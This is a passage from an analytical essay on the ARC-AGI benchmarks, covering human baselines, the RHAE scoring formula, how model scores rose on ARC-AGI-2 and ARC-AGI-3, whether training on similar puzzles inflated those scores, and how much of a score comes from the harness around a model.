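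Chollet and colleagues also tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who received \$115–150 for a 90-minute session plus \$5 for each puzzle they solved. The team kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. They also matched the average difficulty of the public, semi-private and private sets to within one percentage point. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background weren't clearly related to performance, which suggests the puzzles don't favor any particular training.

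People took considerably longer to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives average times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Chollet and colleagues' average of 2.7 minutes, or roughly 160 seconds, but even their average is more than five times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

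ARC Prize often describes the puzzles as 100% solvable by humans. This is true of people as a group, and for ARC-AGI-2 it is true by design, because the team kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved. Individuals score lower on average. Vahdati and colleagues give the average test-taker's score as 60% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77% for the average crowdworker on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of attempts at individual test grids succeeded, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. A model that scores 80% therefore does better than the typical participant, but it still fails puzzles that some participants solved.

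### From 3% to 95%

In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, or about three or four puzzles out of 120. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Scores then rose in about 16 months to almost the level reached on the first test.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 3.0% | ARC Prize, semi-private set |
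| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.0% | Kaggle contest, private set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | ARC Prize, verified |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Late 2025 | 54% | ARC Prize, verified |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 89.2% | ARC Prize's table of results |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |

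GPT-6 Astra's score is self-reported, so Claude Fable 5's is safer to cite. The difference between the two may not be meaningful. With 120 puzzles, its standard error would be about 3.5 points, so a 6-point gap could be due to chance.

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, worked under much tighter limits. Kaggle, the platform that hosts the contest, gave each entry four modest graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, with no internet access. NVARC's system cost about \$0.20 per puzzle. Its 24% score shows what a small, open system could do under those conditions, but is weak evidence of the limits of AI at the time.

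Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, used a refinement loop. The software prompts a model for a candidate solution, checks it against the example pairs, and returns any errors for the model to fix, repeating until the solution reproduces every example. Some refinement systems write their candidates in Python and others in plain English. ARC Prize (2025) reported in its review of the year's contest that Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from \$0.81 to about \$31. The method needs a way to check candidates, which ARC puzzles provide but many real problems don't.

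Vahdati and colleagues found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever the technique, and took this as evidence of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That conclusion looks doubtful for frontier models. In the same survey, Gemini 3 Deep Think's score fell only from above 96% to 84.6%. Claude Fable 5's drop is even smaller.

### Are the puzzles still unfamiliar?

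ARC Prize itself suspects that practice explains part of the rise. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colors to the digits 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC, so the model must have learned these color assignments in training.

This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising for a public dataset released in 2019, but not that private puzzles leaked. A model could also have learned the color code from a few web pages without training on any puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the foundation can't tell how much this familiarity helped, or whether any developer intended it.

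The more serious concern is that a developer could train a model on similar puzzles, as with DyVal's generated graphs. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could work for ARC. A model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of examples, enough that any new puzzle would be close to one the model has practiced. In Chollet's terms, the model's skill would then come from experience rather than an ability to generalize.

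Contestants have openly trained on extra ARC-like puzzles. By 2024 they could use a collection of 400,000, and NVARC relied heavily on synthetic ones. The frontier developers disclose less. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. It is unknown whether either model also trained on millions of generated puzzles.

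But practice alone doesn't explain the history of ARC scores very well. By Chollet and colleagues' estimate, developers made their language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, yet the ARC record barely moved. ARC Prize says that models without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although public ARC material had been available to their developers for years. The 11% ceiling for systems with fixed weights is also hard to explain by practice alone. Something about working on the problem during the test made a large difference to scores on the puzzles.

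OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, only 4 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning stage. The large increase came later, with o3. ARC Prize therefore overstates how clear the signal was when it calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of this kind of reasoning. Reasoning and practice may also work together, since training a model on successful solutions to generated puzzles teaches it to reason about that kind of puzzle in particular.

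A system can score well on ARC without being generally capable. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than a frontier model, and no prior training on text. It repeatedly revises a draft answer and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle, looking for the most compact description of the puzzle's examples. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles.

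CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so dense sampling can't explain its score, and on a narrow reading of Chollet's formula it learns very efficiently. But its designer built assumptions about grids into the network, and it can't do anything except solve these puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance on other tasks. People who do well on similar puzzles tend to do well on other mental tasks, but small solvers such as CompressARC show that this link can't be assumed for machines.

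Beger and colleagues tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. They asked five models to write a program for the rule, judge whether new input–output pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) produced the correct output grid 84–89% of the time. The five models each succeeded at all of the other tasks on only 21–58% of puzzles.

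Much of that drop would occur even if a model's errors were independent. A model with an 85% chance of passing each use would then pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues recognize this, and found that the models did somewhat better than such a calculation predicts. They also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another use wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is little evidence of self-contradiction, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Each use also began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. The failures seem better explained by unreliability than by a superficial understanding of the rule. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

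Scores for producing the output grid fell on 50 newly written puzzles, and no model managed all five uses on more than 8% of them. This would be expected if familiarity had helped on the public set. However, the new puzzles are probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and the only people who tried them were on the research team, so difficulty may account for much of the fall. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort.

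To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new puzzles that people find exactly as hard as the old ones, or a full account of what each model had practiced on. Without either, the experience term in Chollet's formula is unknown for every frontier model, and a score of 95% can't show how efficiently a model learns. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper recommends making private tasks deliberately unlike the public examples, so that practicing on the public tasks helps less with the private ones.

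## What does a test measure when the rules and the goal are hidden?

A grid puzzle comes with worked examples that show the solver what kind of answer to give. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of short games without examples, so players have to work out what their moves do and how to win. Even so, the best verified score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

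### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions are no advantage and a model can reason for any length of time. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and explains how to submit a move. Beyond that, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

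In vc33, a public game discussed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30 Day Learnings*, the player has to change the volumes of objects until their levels match preset heights. A newcomer sees only colored shapes. They might click on one, notice what changes, and work out what each action does after a few more clicks. Then they have to guess that the heights matter and plan the clicks needed to reach them. ARC Prize calls these abilities exploration, modeling (learning to predict what an action will do), goal-setting, and planning and execution.

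The first level of a game is easy on purpose, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In the game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. Designers can't use letters, digits, pictures of familiar objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go", because the games should require only Core Knowledge priors. Each game goes by a four-character code, since a descriptive name might give away the goal.

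### How ARC Prize chooses the games

Human designers make the games by hand, and each new one has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. ARC Prize considers two of its games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solving programs combined. For example, two games that each need a 200-line program would fail if one program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both. If the shortest shared program had 250 lines, the games would pass, even though reusing logic saves 150 lines. This check catches near-duplicates, but the set can still contain games that reward similar strategies.

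Automated players then make random moves, for up to a million steps, to confirm that random play doesn't win any level after the first. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper sets the limit at one success in 10,000 tries. The limit is looser for first levels, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about undirected search, because the winning entry in a summer 2025 preview contest was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried as many of those as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full test came out, no frontier language model reached 1%, though the games were different.

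About ten members of the public try each remaining game, which passes only if at least two of them complete every level without having seen the game before. ARC Prize tested 486 people on 414 candidate games this way. The rule guarantees that some people can solve each game, but hard games can still pass. A game that only one person in ten could solve would have about a 26% chance of passing with ten testers.

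Of the 135 games in the finished test, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for the annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. To show how little scores on the public games mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

### How well do people do?

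At launch, ARC Prize announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The comparison is misleading because, as with ARC-AGI-2, the human figure describes people as a group, while the AI figure is one model's average, with a penalty for extra moves. An online critic called the comparison "basically p-hacking" (*momom2's Shortform*), meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its method and later released the human replays for the public games.

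Those replays give a better idea of how individuals do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, while only two of 14 solved bp35. Alberto claims in the essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers, especially as the private games are harder.

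### Scoring by number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline. Reasoning steps don't count as moves. If the baseline for level $\ell$ is $h_\ell$ moves and the model completes it in $a_\ell$, the level score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. The game score is

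$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell\ \text{completed}} \ell}{\sum_\ell \ell}\right)$$

and the final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, and the baselines for the first three are 10, 20 and 30 moves. If a model completes those levels in 20, 20 and 60 moves and gets no further, its level scores are 0.25, 1 and 0.25. Multiplying them by the weights 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.25 + 2 + 0.75 = 3, and dividing by 15, the total weight of all five levels, gives a game score of 20%. The second term in the formula caps the score at 6/15, or 40%, so the model couldn't have made up for the missing levels by playing the first three faster.

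The paper's formula assumes five levels, but its design rules require at least six. With a sixth level, the same run would score 3/21, or about 14%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage models from trying everything until something works, so the score falls quickly. A model that completes every level with twice the baseline number of moves gets 25%, and one that needs three times the baseline gets 11%. Partial efficiency still earns partial credit, so Momom2 overstates the effect when he argues that the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best human. But a model can complete many levels slowly and still get a low score. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so some levels count as failures although the model might have solved them eventually.

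In the March version of the test, the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, and the maximum level score was 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that on April 14 the baseline became the median among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number did, and the maximum rose to 115%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, and the old baseline was tight enough for this to matter. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because extra efficiency on the other levels earned nothing. ARC Prize puts the overall effect of the changes at about half a percentage point, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to models' scores at the time. The changes alone raised Claude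 Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%.

The revised paper is inconsistent about the new maximum. Its text gives 115%, but its formula caps the ratio of moves at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current scoring documentation also gives 115%. The difference matters mainly near the top of the scale. Under the documented rule, a model that earns the maximum on the first four of five levels can take up to 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could take up to 68% more.

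### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The verified scores below are for the semi-private games. Alberto reports the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report the two highest scores.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
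| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort, Standard harness) | September 2026 | 62.7% |

With 55 games, the standard error of a score is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. But the two models didn't run under quite the same conditions. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at its "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, but the two companies may not mean the same thing by "high".

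The 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too low. OpenAI blames the official test setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings like the ones OpenAI enabled are fair.

These percentages aren't shares of games solved, and they can't be compared with scores on the earlier tests, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model completed every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline in 63% of the games and scored zero in the rest. Opus 5 solved five public games that no earlier model had beaten, so efficiency wasn't the only thing that improved. But even if it had completed only the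 same levels as GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have earned nearly all of its higher score by using half as many moves.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This result comes from a second harness, which preserves more of the model's reasoning between moves and on which Astra scored 99.9%. The 96% figure can't come from the runs that scored 62.7%, because a model that beat the median tester on nearly every level would score far higher.

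The comparison is also narrower than it sounds, and perhaps more flattering to Astra. The median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so on the last level of bp35 it is based on only two of the 14 testers. The comparison also counts only moves, not money. The 62.7% run cost about \$26,000, or roughly \$475 per game. Human testers received around \$130 for a session of about nine games, plus \$5 for each game they solved, or less than \$20 per game.

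### Is it harder to find the rules or to use them?

A single score can't show whether a model misread the grid, missed a rule, chose the wrong goal or planned badly. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these failures with simpler games. In each game, the model draws a path across a grid from a start cell to a goal cell. It knows the goal but not the rules that decide which paths are valid. When it submits a wrong path, the game highlights the cells that break a rule. The team generates new games with an automated pipeline and scores models with RHAE, using its own members as the human baseline.

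On eight public games, the researchers compared two prompts of the same length. One gave general advice about forming and testing hypotheses, and the other stated the game's actual rules. With the rules, Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 63.6 to 97.8, and it completed all five levels in all 40 runs. The score of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 9.1 to 10.1. Opus 5 struggled almost entirely with discovering the rules, whereas Qwen could hardly use them even when given them. The test covered only easy opening levels and ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so the results might differ in longer games.

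Nobody has run the same comparison on ARC-AGI-3, where the goal is hidden too. ARC Prize argues that reading the grid doesn't hold frontier models back, partly because a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. The *Witness* results support this only for some models. The *Witness* games normally describe the board in text symbols. When Ning and colleagues replaced that description with the raw 64 by 64 grid, Opus 5's score barely changed, but Opus 4.8's fell from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi K3's from 24.6 to 8.7. So some of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 may come from reading grids better rather than discovering rules better.

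### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize attributes the higher scores to better general reasoning. It records the models' reasoning during games, and for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* it had coding agents compare those records with a written strategy for each public game. In Opus 5's records, ARC Prize staff saw the model translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections, which they hadn't seen a model do before. Astra turned game mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of a game.

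These observations are good evidence of how the models solved the games, but weak evidence of where the skill came from. A model trained on generated lookalike games would probably pick up useful notation too. ARC Prize calls such training domain-specific overfitting and wants its official scores to exclude it as far as possible, but it can't inspect companies' training data. Making the private games unlike the public ones helps only partly, because they all share the same grid, controls and level structure.

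If the models had become better at reasoning about unfamiliar games, their scores should also have risen on Witness, whose 17 test games are private. The table compares the two tests and gives Witness scores for the first five levels and for all 20.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, 5 levels | Witness, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
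| Claude Fable 5 | around 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

The first five levels mostly test whether a model can discover the rules, and the gains on them are small. Opus 5 scored about a third higher than Opus 4.8 on these levels, but 20 times higher on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly lower on these levels. Fable 5 beat both. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their newer models on games resembling ARC-AGI-3.

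Over all 20 levels, however, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Opus 5 scored five times as much as Opus 4.8, and Astra scored more than three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra finished 10 of its 85 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished none. The later levels use bigger grids and depend more on planning with rules that the model has already found. The higher scores therefore suggest progress in planning, at least in games like these.

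The small gains on the early levels are also partly due to the harness. Ning and colleagues' software describes the board in text and stores the model's hypotheses about the rules, which helps weaker models most. With a minimal harness closer to ARC Prize's, Opus 4.8 scored 3.3 and Opus 5 scored 11.3, more than three times as much. The ratio is still far larger on ARC-AGI-3, but the starting score there was only 1.5%, which exaggerates the difference.

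An early Witness test gave a more specific sign of practice. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the genre. But the model may not have needed special training. Some Witness games borrow their rules from a 2016 video game that people have documented online, so a model could have learned them from ordinary web pages.

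Some anecdotal evidence supports the other side. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room game that its author built in April 2026 and tried on successive models. The player has to collect three keys and work out how to operate a rotating room. Opus 5 was the first model to finish, and practice on colored grids can't easily explain that. But this is only one game, and the author had already published articles about it.

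The two explanations also overlap more than people in the debate tend to assume. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public games with hidden rules, then tested it on their private games with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests, with the clearest gains in decoding ciphers and choosing informative experiments. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned nothing from the same training. So practice on such games can make a model better at discovering rules elsewhere, but the effect in this experiment was modest.

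The models most likely improved in general and had also practiced. General improvement explains the results on the longer Witness games well, while practice would help explain why scores rose so much faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on the early levels of Witness. How much each contributed is unclear, because RHAE counts only the moves a model makes after a game begins, not the games it played in training.

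## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the software around it?

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, from the same 55 games. The main difference was the harness, the software around the model. A harness affects little beyond the wording and format of the prompt when a test has one question and one answer, but in a game that takes hundreds of moves, it also controls what the model can remember.

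### What a harness can add

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so for every move the harness has to send it the current board and whatever it has saved from earlier moves. All of this must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's harness kept up to 175,000 characters of history in July 2026. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 boards. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so the first moves could be missing from the history before the model finishes the level.

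When space runs out, a harness can drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. It can also return the model's earlier reasoning with each new board, so the model doesn't have to work out the game again. Some harnesses let the model save notes in files, or give it tools to search its history and run code.

Other harnesses supply a strategy. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called WorldModeler, whose prompt of about 600 lines tells the model to write a simulator of the game in Python and keep updating it. People devise strategies like this, so a higher score may partly reflect their understanding of the task.

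### The Duke harness

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. Duke University's harness let the model run Python code to search and reorganize the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness on a variant of the game tr87, up from 0% without it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

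The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to unseen ones. These two results only weakly support that. Neither game was among the three that the researchers worked with, and the harness made an enormous difference on one and none on the other, so the gains did carry over, but unreliably. The game with no gain, bp35, is also unusually hard for people.

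ARC Prize has a better argument that doesn't depend on this experiment. With enough human instruction in the harness, a model can score well on ARC-AGI-3 without getting better at anything else. ARC Prize wants to test models under the same conditions as the human testers, who had no briefing and no tools. It therefore barred task-specific harnesses from its official ranking, where every model was to get the same short prompt and no tools. Results from custom harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, and ARC Prize doesn't normally verify them.

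The paper describes official testing as using no harness, but software still has to send the boards and save the replies, and its details affect the scores. The original prompt stated that a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, so they had no notes to carry over. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation therefore rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because this would have cost about \$40,000. Those six presumably include GPT-5.5, so the new prompt may account for part of the rise from its 0.43% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

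The line between model and harness can also move. A company can run tools behind its API without ARC Prize seeing them, and ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to end up behind the API too. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and blamed two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI then ran the model through its own API with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

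The title of OpenAI's post says that the settings "tripled" its scores, which is accurate if the starting point is 13.3%. Both scores are for the 25 public games. The official 7.8% is for the 55 semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would wrongly suggest a nearly fivefold gain. Models have tended to do better on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on them and 1.5% on the semi-private ones. (ARC Prize's current testing policy calls the public games the harder set, which contradicts both its own paper and these scores.)

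The Decoder made a similar mistake when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is a score on the semi-private games. If the two settings had the same proportional effect on those games, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22%, well below Opus 5. This estimate is rough because the gain could easily differ between the two sets.

OpenAI also used ARC Prize's records of human play to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. This estimate is more useful than ARC Prize's figure of 100% for judging how close the model came to an ordinary player.

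OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model did better than the official score suggests. But its comparison used the same model and games both times, so earlier practice on public games can't easily explain the difference. ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra later showed that the harness had a large effect on scores in the semi-private games too.

Chollet replied that harnesses are still not allowed if their designers made them for the benchmark or built in knowledge of its format. He considers API settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He acknowledged that models from different companies might then run under different conditions, but accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Conditions may have differed under the old arrangement too. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested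 OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

Chollet's rule is sensible, but only half of it is easy to enforce. Anyone can check whether a setting is available to all users, but finding out whether a company tuned its compaction on puzzle games before releasing it is much harder.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features to compact long conversations and preserve the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize can pass this reasoning back to the model but can't read it.

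The most widely circulated scores came from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. ARC Prize's results also allow comparisons at the same effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,100 | \$17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,300 | \$18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$40,700 | \$18,800 |
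| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,100 | \$19,300 |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by about a third. At medium effort, it added 60 points and cut the cost by 60%. Higher effort made Astra cheaper to run under both harnesses because the model finished games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls.

Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but almost none under the adapter. Failing a single game could lower a score by up to 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between 98.6% and 99.9%, and ARC Prize normally runs each setting only once. So there's no reason to think "high" is really better than "maximum".

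In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort under the Standard harness. This is puzzling because a model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or access to a fuller record of past moves and replies, may therefore matter more than retained reasoning.

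Constantin also criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which her own publication printed at launch. The first score is from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra still has a very large lead when both use the Standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%.

Her headline, in turn, gives the software too much credit. Astra needed the adapter to get 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's test, with both retained reasoning and compaction, and reached only 38.3% on games that are probably easier.

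How the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% divide between model and harness depends on which is changed first, and neither order is more correct. Changing the model first, under the Standard harness, adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds 37. If the adapter would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol to the 22% estimated above, changing the harness first would add about 15 points, and changing the model would then add 77. The harness's share differs because Astra benefits more from the adapter than GPT-5.6 Sol would.

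The Standard harness score is more useful for ranking models, because the harness runs models from different companies through the same interface. The adapter score better reflects how people use Astra in practice. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with human testers, who remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

### Coding agents with and without a log

Fox and colleagues, the same Duke group, tested a smaller change to the harness with the model fixed. They had coding agents play the 25 public games, with up to 500 moves per game. In one condition, the agent could see recent boards and save its own notes. In the other, the harness also wrote every move, plan and resulting board to a log file that the agent could search with code.

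The log raised average scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. In one recorded example of how it helped, Fable 5 wrote a program that replayed its logged moves through its own simulation of the game, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and used the mismatches to correct a rule. Agents without the log could do this only with boards they had saved themselves.

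The ordinary coding tools seem to have made at least as much difference as the log. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log, so it must have scored at least 20% without it. Its official score, on harder games and with no tools, was 0.43%. The harder games explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

These agents were playing games, so the 16–21 points may not apply to software work. A coding agent can recover much of the task's state without a special log by rereading the code it has changed and rerunning the tests. The log would probably matter more when the agent can't recover earlier observations, such as when it is tracing an occasional fault.

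A harness can also change how efficiently a model plays without making it win more levels. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) compares two harnesses using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same public games. Karten's team built the Continual Harness, which saves working routines as programs that the model can reuse. It completed 64 levels and scored 20.54% for \$774. The other harness, Hermes, completed 70 levels but scored 8.25% for \$5,674.

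Hermes scored lower because it averaged 15.3 times the human baseline number of moves on the levels it completed, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness, and RHAE penalizes extra moves heavily. However, Continual Harness had to stop at five times the baseline on any level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 moves. Hermes's looser limit inflated its cost, average number of moves and count of completed levels, but had little effect on the scores, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4%.

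### What a score report has to state

Anyone reporting a score should at least name the model, its reasoning effort, the harness and the set of tasks. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the company behind the Strands Agents software, compares scores from different sets of tasks. It says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, and attributes the gap from the official 30.16% to the harness. But the run covered 25 games, evidently the public ones, while the official score is for the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result, and even if it is correct, the two scores don't show how much the harness added.

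A report should also give the exact prompt, the tools available and the version of the scoring rules. Fox and colleagues had to rescore older runs before comparing them with their own, because ARC Prize had changed the scoring formula. That change alone raised the score of one harness, Arcgentica, from 36.1% to 39.0% on the same recorded games.

Limits on moves and spending also affect scores. ARC Prize states a cap of \$10,000 per run, but all the Astra runs in the table above cost more. If ARC Prize stopped an earlier model at the cap, that model had a smaller budget than Astra, which may partly explain its lower score.

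Anyone reporting a score should state how many runs there were and whether the score is their average or the best of them. Fox and colleagues' highest result, 97.4% for Fable 5, is a best-of-two score, so it can't be compared directly with ARC Prize's single-run scores.

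## Can models reason about what they see?

Tests of visual reasoning give a model a picture and a question about it, whereas a language model normally receives ARC-AGI puzzles as digits.

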